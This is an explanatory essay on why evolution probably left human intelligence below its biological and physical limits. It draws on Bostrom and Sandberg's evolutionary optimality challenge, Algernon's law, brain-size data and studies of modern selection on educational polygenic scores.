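# Why evolution did not push human intelligence to its limit

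## What is claimed, and the biology behind it

Natural selection produced human intelligence, but it need not have carried it anywhere near the highest level possible. Selection makes inherited traits more common when their bearers leave more surviving offspring. Over several million years, our ancestors' brains more than tripled in volume, and the result was a species capable of mathematics and engineering. Biologists and philosophers have argued about how much higher intelligence could go, both in people with different genes and in other kinds of thinking systems.

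The claim is that human intelligence is probably far below what is possible, because natural selection worked on it under several limits. Selection had little time, since the main growth of the brain began only about two million years ago and useful mutations spread slowly. It favoured whatever left more offspring, so intelligence rose only as far as it helped with that. It also acted on a body that had to walk upright, give birth and find enough food for a brain that uses a lot of energy. Each small change had to be useful immediately, whatever it might have led to later. A process with these limits would reach the highest possible intelligence only by a remarkable coincidence.

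Most of these reasons appear in *The Wisdom of Nature* (Bostrom and Sandberg 2008), an essay on when medicine could hope to improve on the evolved human body. The essay calls the opposing intuition the evolutionary optimality challenge: if a change would be an enhancement, why have we not already evolved it? The premises more easily support the claim that human intelligence is below its limit than the claim that it is far below. Each gives a reason to expect a gap, but none by itself establishes the gap's size, which depends on which limit one has in mind.

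### Three ceilings

The *ancestral optimum* is the level of intelligence that left the most descendants under past conditions, given both its benefits and its drawbacks. The *biological ceiling* is the highest intelligence that some human genome could produce in a good environment, even if no one has ever had that genome. The *physical ceiling* is the highest intelligence that any system made of any material could have. The biological ceiling must be at least as high as the ancestral optimum, and the physical ceiling at least as high as the biological one, but the definitions don't determine how far apart they are.

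A species can be at its ancestral optimum and still be far below the other limits. Bats that hunt in open air have small brains for their bodies, which Bostrom and Sandberg connect with high nutritional demands and low cognitive ones. If one such species has the best brain for its way of life, a slightly cleverer bat would need more extra food than its cleverness brought in. But bats that hunt among obstacles have larger brains on much the same body plan, so bat genomes can clearly build a larger brain than this species has, and its biological ceiling is above its ancestral optimum.

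The physical limit is higher still, because living cells can use only a few of the materials that physics allows. DNA codes for proteins, which work in water and exert weak chemical forces. Adding a pair of carbon atoms to a diamond surface takes about twenty times the energy that powers most enzyme reactions, so no animal has diamond teeth, even though they would be useful. Bostrom and Sandberg say that animals, including humans, could not have evolved silicon chips either.

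The premises of the claim therefore explain different gaps. A population could fall short of its own ancestral optimum because conditions changed faster than its genes did. That optimum might lie well below the biological ceiling because selection favors leaving offspring over being intelligent, and because intelligence places demands on the body. The biological ceiling is lower than the physical one because of the limits of protein and water. The objection that more intelligence would already have evolved if it were worth having concerns only the ancestral optimum. Even if correct, it would not rule out a gap between that optimum and the biological ceiling, or between the biological ceiling and the physical one.

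### What intelligence means, and what the tests measure

Intelligence here means the general ability to solve problems across many kinds of task, including unfamiliar ones. Lee and Morris (2025), in a review of genetic research on intelligence, use a similar dictionary definition, the ability to acquire and apply knowledge, and distinguish it from the *g* factor and IQ. The *g* factor is the common factor that statisticians extract from scores on different mental tests. IQ is a composite score from a battery of such tests, and it tracks *g* more closely when the battery is more reliable.

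The *g* factor exists because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on the others. It typically accounts for about 40 per cent of the variation in overall performance, according to *General cognitive function and the brain's structural connectome*, and people's ranking on it hardly depends on which set of tests they take. That is good evidence that the tests measure something general. Narrower abilities and chance account for the rest of the variation, which is more than half.

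Psychologists convert raw IQ test results to a scale with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation, a measure of spread, of 15. About two-thirds of people score within one standard deviation of the mean, between 85 and 115, and about one person in 44 scores 130 or higher, at least two standard deviations above it. An IQ score therefore shows how far a person is from the average, relative to how much people differ. The scale has no true zero, so a person who scores 140 does not have twice the intelligence of one who scores 70. On a normal curve, only one person in about 76 billion would reach 200. That is roughly nine times the number of people now alive, so nobody could calibrate a test at that level.

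For the same reasons, the IQ scale does not extend to other species or to machines. A chimpanzee's failure on a vocabulary test shows only that the test was made for people. Adding up different subtests is justified by a pattern of correlations among humans, and that pattern need not hold elsewhere. A pocket calculator, for example, is better than anyone at arithmetic but can do nothing else in the battery. If a machine answered every item correctly, the test could not show how far it was above the best human scorer. Claims about intelligence "far above" ours therefore have to be stated in terms of which problems a system can solve and how fast, rather than in IQ points.

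### The genetic terms, with one example

An isolated population of 1,000 people has 2,000 copies of each stretch of DNA considered here, because everyone inherits one copy from each parent. Suppose a mutation alters one copy in one child. The old and new versions of the stretch are called *alleles*, and in this example each copy of the new allele adds one point to its carrier's IQ. Most real alleles do far less, because intelligence, like most traits, depends on an extremely large number of sites with tiny effects.

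*Fitness* is the expected number of surviving offspring, here relative to the population average. If people leave two surviving children on average and carriers of the new allele leave 2.02, the allele has a *selection coefficient*, written *s*, of 0.01, because its carriers leave one per cent more offspring. The calculation does not include the IQ point itself. An allele that added ten points but left its carriers with two per cent fewer surviving children would have an *s* of −0.02, and selection would tend to remove it.

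The one per cent advantage is an average over many carriers, but a new allele starts in just one person. If that person has two children, each has an even chance of inheriting it, so there is a one in four chance that neither does and the allele is lost despite its advantage. *Genetic drift* is this kind of random change in how common an allele is. It is stronger in small populations, because each family's children make up a larger share of the next generation.

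If the allele survives its risky early generations, it will tend to become more common. When all 2,000 copies are of the new kind, it has reached *fixation*.

*Heritability* is the share of the differences in a trait, within one population, that is due to genetic differences. People often misread it, and the example shows why. Let *p* be the proportion of copies that are of the new kind, and *a* the effect of each copy. With random mating, this one site contributes 2*p*(1 − *p*)*a*² to the variance of scores, which is the square of their standard deviation. Halfway to fixation, with *p* = 0.5 and *a* = 1, the contribution is 0.5 out of a total of 15² = 225, or about 0.2 per cent. At fixation, *p* = 1 and everyone has two more points than they would have had with the old allele, but the site adds nothing to heritability because nobody differs in it. (The gain would not show on a test re-centred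 on 100 either.) High heritability is therefore no sign that selection has acted on a trait, since selection that runs to completion removes the differences that heritability measures.

### The timeline

A generation is the average age of parents when their children are born, and 25 years is a reasonable figure for the whole human line. *Generation Length* cites parentage tests that give an average of 24.6 years for chimpanzees, and *Ancient DNA reveals a family ossuary and long-distance migration* includes a survey that gives 25.6 for hunter-gatherer mothers. Fathers tend to be a few years older than mothers, so using 25 years may slightly overstate the number of generations.

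The least certain date is the first one, when the human and chimpanzee lines separated. In *Parting ways*, d'Oliveira Coelho, Anemone and colleagues (2026) collected 202 published molecular estimates of this date. They pooled the estimates based on whole genomes and got 8.0 million years ago, with a range of 7.3 to 8.7 million. *Complete sequencing of ape genomes* gives 5.5 to 6.3 million. The older date fits the fossils better. *Sahelanthropus*, an ape from Chad about 7.2 million years old, has features of the human line, and if it belongs to either line, the split must have happened before then. D'Oliveira Coelho and colleagues also found that molecular dates cluster just above the ages of famous fossils, which suggests that the minimum ages used in the models made the estimates more recent. The difference matters little for the argument about intelligence, since either date allows more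 than 200,000 generations.

The volumes in the table come from *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* (Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve, 2023), a compilation of measurements of the space inside fossil skulls. For comparison, living chimpanzees average 405 millilitres.

| Point in the human line | Years ago | Generations ago | Mean brain volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split from chimpanzees | 5.5–8 million | 220,000–320,000 | 360–370 ml (*Sahelanthropus*, one skull) |
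| *Australopithecus afarensis* | 3.9–3.0 million | 156,000–120,000 | 446 ml |
| Early *Homo* (*Homo habilis*) | about 2 million | 80,000 | 609 ml |
| Earliest known *Homo sapiens* | about 300,000 | 12,000 | 1,499 ml (29 Ice Age skulls of various dates) |
| Start of farming | about 10,000 | 400 | 1,330 ml (living people) |

The date for *Homo sapiens* is that of the fossils from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco, which *Dentition of the Mugharet El'Aliya Fossil Human Maxilla, Morocco* describes as the earliest widely recognised members of our lineage. Genetic evidence places our last common ancestor with the Neanderthals between 765,000 and 550,000 years ago, according to *Early hominins from Morocco basal to the Homo sapiens lineage*, so our branch had already been separate for at least 10,000 generations by the time the Jebel Irhoud people lived.

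Brain size increased unevenly. Gingerich (2022), in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, found that it changed relatively little from 3.2 to 2.0 million years ago, underwent a sustained increase until 1.5 million years ago, changed relatively little again until 0.7 million years ago, and then underwent another sustained increase until about 10,000 years ago. Researchers dispute what happened towards the end of that last period. In the models in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization* (Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024), brains instead grew gradually relative to bodies within each species, and faster in the later species. The two studies conflict over whether there were long pauses, but in both, much of the growth came late.

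By Gingerich's dates, the two periods of increase lasted about 1.2 million years in total, or 48,000 generations, which gives some support to the premise that selection had little time. But Gingerich also estimated the typical change from one generation to the next at 0.15 standard deviations, about the same as biologists measure in living populations. A hundred such steps in one direction would total fifteen standard deviations. The growth took tens of thousands of generations, so most of the steps must have cancelled out. At least for brain volume, the slowness of evolution alone looks like a poor explanation of why growth stopped where it did.

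### How weak a guide brain size is

Fossils preserve almost nothing about a brain except its volume, so the relation between volume and intelligence is important. The best current estimate of the correlation in healthy people is 0.24, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. It comes from *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations* (Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues, 2022), the largest meta-analysis of the question, which combined 194 samples with more than 26,000 people. Correcting for samples with an unusually narrow or wide range of scores raised the estimate to 0.29.

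Earlier estimates were higher. The first study to use brain scans reported 0.51, and a meta-analysis in 2005 found 0.33. Some researchers still defend about 0.40 for the best intelligence tests, but Pietschnig and colleagues ran the analysis under every set of choices they considered reasonable and got results from 0.10 to 0.37. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* cites a single British sample of 18,426 people that gave 0.276.

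A correlation of 0.24 means that differences in brain volume account for about 6 per cent of the variation in scores. Someone whose brain is one standard deviation larger than average has an expected IQ of 103.6, but the scores of people with brains that size would still vary almost as much as those of people in general. Of two people picked at random, the one with the larger brain would have the higher score about 58 per cent of the time.

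The link is still probably causal. Lee and Morris note that it also holds between siblings, which rules out some explanations based on who marries whom. They also cite a genetic study in which all 24 of the DNA sites most strongly associated with brain volume affected intelligence in the same direction as brain volume. That pattern weakened as larger studies added more sites, and Lee and Morris suspect that volume is a proxy for something else, perhaps the number of nerve cells in certain regions.

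Brain volume is even harder to interpret between species. Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* notes that a cow's brain is more than 100 times the size of a mouse's, but the cow is no cleverer. Neanderthal brains averaged 1,415 millilitres, more than human brains do today. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* reports that *Homo floresiensis*, a metre-tall species from Indonesia with a brain of about 430 millilitres, made sophisticated tools.

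The correlation between brain size and IQ among living people does not carry over to comparisons between species. The average human brain is 925 millilitres larger than a chimpanzee's, or about seven standard deviations, assuming a standard deviation of roughly 130 millilitres. At 3.6 IQ points per standard deviation, the gap would be about 26 points, but the actual gap in intelligence is far larger. Much of the difference must come from how the brain is built and wired, so a limit on the size of the human head need not be a limit on human intelligence.

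## If greater intelligence would help us, why did we not evolve it?

If better wiring can raise intelligence without a larger head, natural selection has had a long time to produce it. Mutations that affect the brain arise in every generation, and one that made its carriers more intelligent without otherwise harming their survival or reproduction should have spread by now. Anyone who thinks human genomes could produce far more intelligence therefore has to explain why they don't already.

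### Algernon's law

*Algernon's Law* (Yudkowsky 1996) states the presumption against easy gains most bluntly: any simple major enhancement to human intelligence is a net evolutionary disadvantage. Eliezer Yudkowsky, later a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, was a teenager when he published it as a web page, and he revised it in 1999. The law is named after the mouse in Daniel Keyes's story *Flowers for Algernon*, whose surgically raised intelligence does not last.

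The human brain grew recently and many of its mechanisms are new, so Yudkowsky thought that few of them could be entangled enough to prevent further change. A simple mutation that greatly raised intelligence would then have had ample opportunity to occur and spread. If we still lack such a mutation, he reasoned, it must have side effects that reduce the number of offspring its carriers have by more than the extra intelligence raises it.

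The law covers only changes simple enough to arise by mutation, and "disadvantage" refers to the number of offspring, not to a person's happiness or usefulness. Yudkowsky wrote the page as a guide to getting round the law. One of his routes is to give one mental ability extra nerve cells and leave others with fewer. Skill at chess would have been little use to an ancestor who failed to notice a tiger, but a modern specialist can live with a few blind spots. Another route is to make several changes at once that would each be harmful alone but that compensate for one another's faults. Natural selection would take a very long time to produce such a combination. The law therefore leaves room for large improvements if they are complicated or if we can live with their drawbacks.

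Changes meant to increase intelligence could have drawbacks. *Nootropics and Algernon's Law*, a 1997 post to a mailing list for enthusiasts of human enhancement, describes an experiment in which inducing electric currents in the frontal cortex made people perform worse, because the currents added noise. Stimulating one ability might work better, but that ability would then take more than its share of the resources that the brain normally spreads among many abilities.

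In *Algernon's Law*, the pseudonymous writer gwern (2013) later applied the argument to nootropics, the drugs and supplements people take to sharpen their thinking. Gwern expects most of them to fail, but allows for loopholes. For example, a drug might work by making the brain use more energy, which was a serious drawback when food was scarce but is a trivial one now. A reader on the forum Hacker News objected that practice on test questions also raises IQ scores, but that is hardly an exception to the law, because practice raises the score without making anyone more intelligent.

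### Trade-offs between mental abilities

The psychologists Thomas Hills and Ralph Hertwig reached a similar position in 2011 from experiments on attention and memory. In an interview with Medical Xpress (2011), Hills compared intelligence with height. It might be nice to be eight feet tall, he said, but most hearts could not pump blood up that far. He and Hertwig think that intelligence, like height, stopped rising when the drawbacks of having more began to outweigh the benefits. The comparison supports their view less than it seems to, because a giraffe's heart pumps blood about two metres up to its brain. The limit on height therefore comes from the human heart as it now is, not from hearts in general.

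Hills and Hertwig describe two kinds of trade-off. One arises within a single task, when a person can have too much of a useful ability. Their main example is concentration. Suppose that working on something for *t* seconds brings a return of *F*(*t*), which grows more and more slowly, and that switching to the next thing takes *T* seconds. The average return per second is then *F*(*t*)/(*t* + *T*). In their illustration, *F*(*t*) = 1 − e^(−0.6*t*) and *T* is five seconds, so it is best to switch after about 2.9 seconds. Someone who works for ten seconds before switching has an average return over a third lower.

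A drug that prolongs concentration should therefore help people who give up too early and harm those who already switch at the right moment. Hills and Hertwig cite some results of this kind. In one study, the wakefulness drug modafinil improved performance only among people with lower IQs. In another, amphetamines improved the performance of low scorers on a word-association task but lowered the performance of high scorers.

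The other kind of trade-off is between tasks. The Russian psychologist Alexander Luria studied a man, Shereshevskii, whose memory seemed to have no limit, but who found faces hard to recognise because he noticed every change of expression. Savants often combine one spectacular skill with poor performance elsewhere. Even people with a good working memory, the ability to hold several things in mind at once, often fail to hear their own name across a noisy room. Hills and Hertwig argue that if selection has already found the best balance between two abilities, pushing one further must lose more than it gains.

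These examples explain the balance between abilities better than the overall level. If every gain in one ability came out of another, there would be no *g* factor, because high scores on one test would go with low scores on others. Trade-offs could still exist alongside a *g* factor, just as every household has to choose between a larger house and a better car, but rich households tend to have both. People might differ in how much mental capacity they have as well as in how they divide it, and trade-offs in how they divide it would not explain why the total is not higher. Most of the experiments also concern drugs given to brains that had already developed, and a genome that produced a different brain might involve different trade-offs.

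Hills and Hertwig leave open the possibility of improving the mind, but they think we need to know which constraints held an ability back before we try to raise it. They call a general "supermind", better at everything, extremely unlikely. That goes further than their evidence, because the rule that enhancements do more harm than good holds only for a mind already at its optimum, and only when harm and good are measured by evolutionary fitness.

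### Three kinds of answer

In *The evolutionary argument against cognitive enhancement research is weak*, JanBrauner (2019) rejects the everyday version of the presumption, which holds that evolution has already optimised thinking because it is useful, so simple changes to brain chemistry are unlikely to improve it. JanBrauner's counterexamples are iodine supplements and coffee. Neither is strong evidence against Algernon's law. Iodine raises intelligence in people whose diet lacks it, but only by restoring normal function. Coffee has a modest effect, and the law concerns major enhancements.

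The evolutionary optimality challenge is a more careful version of this question. Bostrom and Sandberg compare evolution to a great engineer and look for ways the comparison fails, because that is where a much worse engineer could still improve on the work. They find three: changed trade-offs, value discordance and evolutionary restrictions.

*Changed trade-offs* are compromises that suited our ancestors' conditions but no longer suit ours. Adjusting the brain to new conditions may be much easier than designing one, just as fitting a car with new wheels for icy roads takes far less skill than designing the car. Many people now have resources that hunter-gatherers lacked, such as reliable food and surgical help in childbirth, which could allow a larger or more active brain. Demands have changed too. An ancestor who concentrated on one task might have missed a predator, but an office worker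 may need to concentrate on a spreadsheet for hours. *What is Algernon's Law?* adds that a drug that depletes a chemical in the body is less of a problem when people can buy that chemical as a supplement. It also notes that some traits, such as sperm quality, probably matter about as much as they ever did.

*Value discordance* means that what we want differs from what selection favours. This answer applies even if the environment has not changed. Bostrom and Sandberg use compassion as an example. A very compassionate ancestor might have spared an enemy who later returned and defeated him, but his compassion could still have benefited his neighbours. Someone might likewise want a deeper understanding of physics even if gaining it would not lead them to have more children.

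*Evolutionary restrictions* are improvements that selection would have favoured but did not produce. Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021), in *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, renamed this category "evolutionary incapacity", but they kept its three parts:

- *Fundamental inability.* Living things cannot make the improvement at all. An engineer has designed artificial red blood cells that would let people hold their breath for 3.8 hours, but they need materials and pressures that cells cannot provide.
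- *Entrapment in a local optimum.* Every small change to the genome makes it worse, although some larger combination of changes would make it better. Bostrom and Sandberg suggest the appendix as an example.
- *Lag.* The improvement is on its way but has not had time to spread. Dairy farming has favoured adults who can digest milk for 5,000 to 10,000 years, but only about 35 per cent of adults worldwide can do it.

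Fundamental inability is the easiest of these explanations to misuse. Bostrom and Sandberg warn that it applies only if evolution could not produce the result by any means. No animal could grow a silicon chip, but that does not explain why we lack the mental abilities a chip would give us, because more or better nerve cells might have given us some of them. The three explanations also overlap, since a population may stay at a local optimum only because the right combination of mutations takes an extremely long time to occur.

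### Mathematical ability as an example

Suppose a drug or genetic change would make people much better at mathematics, and they would be glad of it, perhaps because it helped them in the job market or because they enjoyed the subject. Why has evolution not already made us that good?

One plausible answer is that the demands on our intelligence have changed. According to Bostrom and Sandberg, hunter-gatherers seem to have had little need to count beyond five or ten, so selection had almost no chance to favour a talent for algebra as such. Bostrom and colleagues infer that fairly small changes to the brain might bring large gains in formal mathematics. Those changes could leave less cortex for smell, planning movements or navigating by landmarks. That loss would have been too harmful for our ancestors, but many people who work at a desk could tolerate it. We then have a reason why evolution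 did not make the change and a reason to want it anyway, and meeting the challenge requires both.

Now suppose this answer is wrong and no evolutionary restriction prevented the change either. Selection could then have made the change but did not, so the change must reduce fitness somehow. That need not rule it out, since we might not mind the loss. But Bostrom and Sandberg say we should be able to form a plausible idea of what the loss is. If we cannot, the change probably has a drawback we have not understood, which could be as bad as a serious medical side effect.

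Researchers engineered "Doogie" mice to make more of a receptor important for memory, and the animals learned better than ordinary mice. Hills and Hertwig ask why wild animals have not evolved such a simple improvement. Bostrom and colleagues point to a possible reason, which is that the mice were also more sensitive to pain. We can only guess whether this drawback was decisive in nature, but memory tests alone would not have revealed it.

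Our ancestors had little use for mathematics, which is a good explanation of why we find calculus difficult. Lack of need explains much less well why we are not better at thinking in general, because the ability to solve unfamiliar problems would have helped our ancestors to hunt, make tools and deal with one another. Bostrom and Sandberg accept that selection may well have favoured this ability.

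### When an evolved level is evidence of a ceiling

Bostrom and Sandberg designed their challenge to judge proposed enhancements. The argument that we are near our limit runs the other way, from the level that evolution produced to the highest level that it could have produced. An evolved level is evidence of a biological ceiling only if all four of these conditions hold:

1. Selection favoured more of the trait.
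2. Selection had enough time.
3. The costs that stopped it are unavoidable, and not just features of past conditions.
4. Small steps, each useful in itself, could reach the better designs.

The condition that selection favoured more intelligence concerns its benefits. If more intelligent people had no more surviving children, intelligence would stop rising even if it had no drawbacks. From its present level we could then infer how much intelligence was useful to our ancestors, but not how much a human genome could produce. The inference fails here because of value discordance, the difference between what evolution selects for and what we value. If evolution had too little time, intelligence may simply not have finished rising, as is the case with the ability to digest milk.

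The condition about drawbacks needs a precise definition, because almost everything has drawbacks. A drawback is unavoidable if it would remain with plenty of food and good medical care. The biological ceiling assumes a good environment, so it does not include limits set by food shortages in the Pleistocene, the ice-age period when most of our brain growth happened, however much they held our ancestors back. But if every genome for a much cleverer brain also caused fatal seizures, that would be a real ceiling.

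Local optima also undermine the inference that human intelligence is near its biological limit, but for a different reason. Even strong selection with plenty of time can stop at a design that is far from the best, because the first steps towards anything better are harmful. Fundamental inability does not undermine the inference. If no human cell can do what a better brain would require, that inability sets the biological limit, and the only room left for improvement is between that limit and the physical one.

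When one of the conditions fails, we lose our reason to think we are at the ceiling, but we do not learn how far away it is. Suppose that intelligence at level *x* raises fitness by 10*x*, while the extra food it requires lowers fitness by *x*². The net gain is greatest when *x* = 5, so that is the ancestral optimum. If food becomes easier to get and the loss is halved, the optimum rises to 10. But we cannot infer from this calculation what level a genome can build, since development might break down at 5.1 or not until 50.

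Even if several conditions fail at once, that only undermines the arguments for a nearby ceiling and doesn't show that the ceiling is distant. We know only that the biological ceiling is at least as high as the intelligence of the cleverest person who has ever lived. Finding out how much higher it might be requires evidence about genes and brains.

### Are the answers too easy to invent?

One can easily imagine an ancestral drawback to almost any improvement. For example, cleverer people may have thought too long before running away from danger. Biologists call such explanations "just-so stories", after Kipling's tales of how animals got their features, and the three kinds of answer seem to make such stories easy to invent.

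Russell Powell and Allen Buchanan made a related criticism, that the original essay assumes evolution makes organisms nearly optimal. Bostrom and colleagues reply that their argument does not rely on this assumption, which they consider false, and that the challenge is meant to find where evolution falls short. Someone who overestimates evolution will get more false alarms from the challenge, but any enhancement that still passes is an even better bet. This is a fair answer to the charge of optimism about evolution, but it does not help with invented stories, because a false story about an ancestral drawback produces a false all-clear. If several plausible stories conflict, Bostrom and Sandberg recommend weighing them by probability or looking for more evidence. That is sensible, but it would not catch a wrong story that has no rival.

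Believers in Algernon's law have the same problem, because they can always suppose that an apparently pure gain has a drawback nobody has noticed. Yudkowsky suggested that dyslexia might be the drawback of an unusual talent for picturing objects from different angles, based on an email that he himself found suspicious. He also admitted that his explanations of side effects were guesses made after the fact, and that he saw basically no way to predict such effects. If any pairing of a strength with a weakness counts in favour of the law, such pairings are poor evidence for it.

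The objection mainly weakens claims to know what held intelligence back. It is a much weaker defense of the argument for a nearby ceiling, which needs all four conditions to be true. One can doubt that argument without proving that food shortages limited the brain, because nobody has shown that the limiting constraints were unavoidable.

The best way to test a claim that a trait has a particular drawback is with evidence other than the trait's present level. For example, if we sleep as much as we do only to save energy, then a drug that keeps people awake should do little more than make them need more food. If sleep also does something else for the brain, the drug should cause harm that extra food cannot prevent. Both explanations fit our present sleeping habits equally well, but an experiment could distinguish them.

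A more contentious example is the proposal by Gregory Cochran, Jason Hardy and Henry Harpending that selection for intelligence made alleles for certain inherited diseases, such as Gaucher's disease, common among Ashkenazi Jews. Hills and Hertwig present this as a clear example of a trade-off. But the evidence that Bostrom and Sandberg describe is circumstantial, including a high proportion of Gaucher's patients in occupations that correlate with high IQ. Genetic drift in a small founding population could have made the same alleles common without any benefit to intelligence. Bostrom and Sandberg note that it would support the hypothesis if healthy people with one copy of such an allele scored higher on intelligence tests than people without it.

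## Selection for offspring, not for intelligence

The level of intelligence that humans evolved is evidence of a ceiling only if selection favoured more intelligence. The usefulness of intelligence does not show that it did, because an ability can help the person who has it, or everyone nearby, without leading to more children. Geneticists have a simple formula relating a trait to family size, and they can check it against data from living populations.

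### How selection moves an average

In a hypothetical group of four adults, two have alleles that put them 10 IQ points above the average and two have alleles that put them 10 points below. If the first two have three and two children, and the others have two and one, then counting each parent once per child gives an average of (30 + 20 − 20 − 10)/8, or 2.5 points above the starting level. If instead one adult from each pair has three children and the other has one, family sizes vary more, but the average stays at the starting level because family size is unrelated to intelligence.

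The general rule is the Robertson–Price result. Let *w* be a person's relative fitness, here counted in actual surviving children, and let *A* be the person's genetic value, the summed effects of the alleles he or she can pass on. Then

change in the mean of *A* = Cov(*w*, *A*)

where the covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. The proof is short. The children's mean is the parents' mean with each parent weighted by *w*, and because *w* averages 1, subtracting the old mean leaves exactly the covariance. Alan Robertson published the result in 1966 in a paper on culling dairy cattle, and George Price generalised it in 1970. It ignores new mutations and the luck of which alleles each child inherits. It also doesn't require the trait to be the cause of the extra children. A trait that merely shares its genes with something else that brings more children will change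 too.

Animal breeders use a version that needs no DNA:

response = heritability × selection differential

A trait's selection differential is the difference between its mean among parents, weighted by number of children, and its mean in the whole population. It equals the correlation between the trait and relative fitness, multiplied by both standard deviations. Suppose intelligence correlates at 0.05 with relative fitness, and relative fitness has a standard deviation of 0.5, which is one child more or fewer when the average is two. The differential is then 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025 standard deviations of intelligence. With a heritability of 0.5, the mean rises by 0.0125 standard deviations, or about 0.19 IQ points, per generation. That is too small to notice in a lifetime, but over 80 generations, or 2,000 years, it would add 15 points.

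If the correlation falls to zero, selection does not change the mean, however heritable or useful intelligence is. If it falls to −0.05, the mean drops by 0.19 points per generation. The correlation can be zero even when intelligence affects family size. When a population is at its ancestral optimum, people far above or far below the average leave fewer children than those in the middle, and the two effects cancel.

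The breeder's equation can mislead because it assumes that genes account for the same share of the trait's link with fitness as they do of the variation in the trait. Well-fed children might grow up cleverer and healthier, and so have larger families, even if their genes were no different from anyone else's. The equation would then predict a rise in intelligence, while the Robertson–Price covariance would correctly predict no change.

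### Alleles for schooling and the number of children

Researchers measure that covariance with a *polygenic score*, which adds up a person's alleles, each weighted by its measured association with a trait. *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment* (Kong, Frigge and colleagues, 2017) used a score that predicts years of schooling. It compared the scores of 109,120 Icelanders with the number of children they had, using Iceland's family trees, which are nearly complete for people born after 1910. People with higher scores had fewer children, and the effect was larger in women.

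| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Change in number of children per standard deviation of the score | −0.084 | −0.054 |
| Average number of children | 2.84 | 2.73 |
| Change in relative fitness | −0.030 | −0.020 |
| Contribution to the next generation's mean score, in standard deviations | −0.015 | −0.010 |

The last row is half the one above it because each parent passes on half of their DNA. Together the two contributions lower the mean by about 0.025 standard deviations per generation, or just under 0.009 per decade. High scorers also have their children later, which slows their contribution to later generations. Allowing for this raises the predicted fall to 0.0104 per decade. Among Icelanders born from 1940 onwards, the mean score fell by 0.0122 per decade, which agrees with the prediction within statistical error.

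One standard deviation of the score corresponds to 3.8 IQ points, so the measured decline is only about 0.04 points per decade. But the score accounts for just 3.74 per cent of the variation in schooling. Kong and colleagues estimate that the full genetic decline could be 0.30 points per decade if the alleles the score misses follow the same pattern, which is a large assumption. They also suspect that the alleles in the score affect schooling partly through long-term planning and willingness to wait, not only through intelligence.

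The whole effect comes from the 18 per cent of children born to mothers aged 21 or younger. Without them, women's scores have no relation to how many children they had. Time spent in education does not fully explain the effect, since the pattern held even among women who had only the compulsory ten years of school. Icelandic men show how the breeder's equation can give a wrong estimate. Men with more schooling had about as many children as other men, or very slightly more, but men with higher scores had fewer, so an estimate from schooling alone would have missed the decline.

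Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui (2022) found the same general pattern in British data. In *Human Capital Mediates Natural Selection in Contemporary Humans*, they calculated 33 polygenic scores for 409,629 people. Scores that predicted more education, higher earnings and better health also predicted fewer children. Over thirty years of births, several scores changed by about 5 per cent of a standard deviation, though emigration or the choice of volunteers could explain some of that. The effects on family size were several times as large in the poorest households as in the richest, and they reversed among older parents.

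Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui explain this with the economics of family size. Higher wages make children more affordable, but they also mean that parents lose more earnings when they spend time on childcare. If the second effect outweighs the first at low incomes and the two roughly balance at high ones, alleles that raise earnings will be associated with smaller families mainly among the poor. On this account, the direction of selection depends on how a society organises work and childcare, and could change within a generation or two.

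The newer paper *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia* reports that selection on education ran in opposite directions in women and men, as it did in several Nordic populations. It also cites a Wisconsin study in which a genetic tendency towards schooling was associated with having fewer children only in men. In Iceland the effect was stronger in women, so figures from any one country can't safely be extended to people in general.

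Environmental changes can easily hide these genetic trends. In one meta-analysis, IQ scores rose by about 3 points per decade between 1932 and 1978, ten times as fast as the largest Icelandic estimate and in the opposite direction. *Human Fertility, Molecular Genetics, and Natural Selection in Modern Societies* gives a similar example from Britain and the Netherlands, where selection should have made women genetically inclined to have their first child earlier, but over fifty years women postponed it by four to five years.

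We can't tell from these modern results what selection favoured in the Pleistocene. Kong and colleagues think alleles associated with more schooling must have been favourable at some time in human history, and some studies of ancient DNA suggest the same. The modern results do show that selection can work against an ability that is valuable to the people who have it.

### Two meanings of "proxy"

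That is possible because people mostly do not use their intelligence to have as many children as they can. Writers on evolution often describe this as selection working through proxies, but they use "proxy" to mean two different things.

Intelligence correlates imperfectly with leaving descendants, as do physical strength and resistance to disease. Selection could improve our thinking only on problems whose solutions affected how many children survived, such as tracking an animal or judging whom to trust. Any ability to solve other problems had to arise as a by-product. This limits both the level of intelligence and its kind, and it makes our ability to do science look like a lucky extension of abilities that evolved for other uses.

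In the other sense, the proxies are our drives. Our ancestors evolved hunger, sexual desire and a wish for status instead of a wish for descendants, and before contraception, satisfying those drives usually produced children. The drives limit intelligence by determining what people think about, since selection cannot favour a talent that nobody uses. They can also direct extra intelligence away from reproduction. Someone who uses it to get a degree and a career may have a first child at 32 instead of 22. This is an example of value discordance, because nothing has gone wrong by that person's own standards.

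### What intelligence brought our ancestors

Biologists disagree about which problems mattered most as the human brain evolved to be larger. *Sizing up human brain evolution* (McElreath, 2018) describes ecological, social and cultural hypotheses. The ecological hypothesis is that intelligence helped people find and process food, including by using tools. The social hypothesis is that it helped them form alliances and outwit rivals. The cultural hypothesis combines the two, since it holds that intelligence benefited people largely by letting them learn useful skills from one another. Mate choice may also have played a role, because if people preferred clever partners, intelligence could have spread even where it didn't help them survive.

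These accounts differ on how long selection would have kept favouring more intelligence. Buried roots do not become harder to find as people get cleverer, so at some point being cleverer yields little extra food. In social competition, rivals also get cleverer, so selection for intelligence could in principle continue until the drawbacks became too great. The argument that we are near a ceiling is therefore stronger if social competition was the main driver.

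Comparisons between species have not settled the matter. *Why big brains?* (Chambers, Heldstab and O'Hara, 2021) found that diet and other ecological factors consistently predict brain size in primates, but also found some support for social life as a predictor. *Linking the evolution of two prefrontal brain regions* found that the distance a primate species travels each day had a clear positive effect on brain size, while population density, a stand-in for social complexity, generally had a weaker effect. Even a strong correlation would not establish the cause. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles (2025) point out in *Why did the human brain size evolve?* that large groups might favour large brains, or brains that grew for other reasons might make large groups possible.

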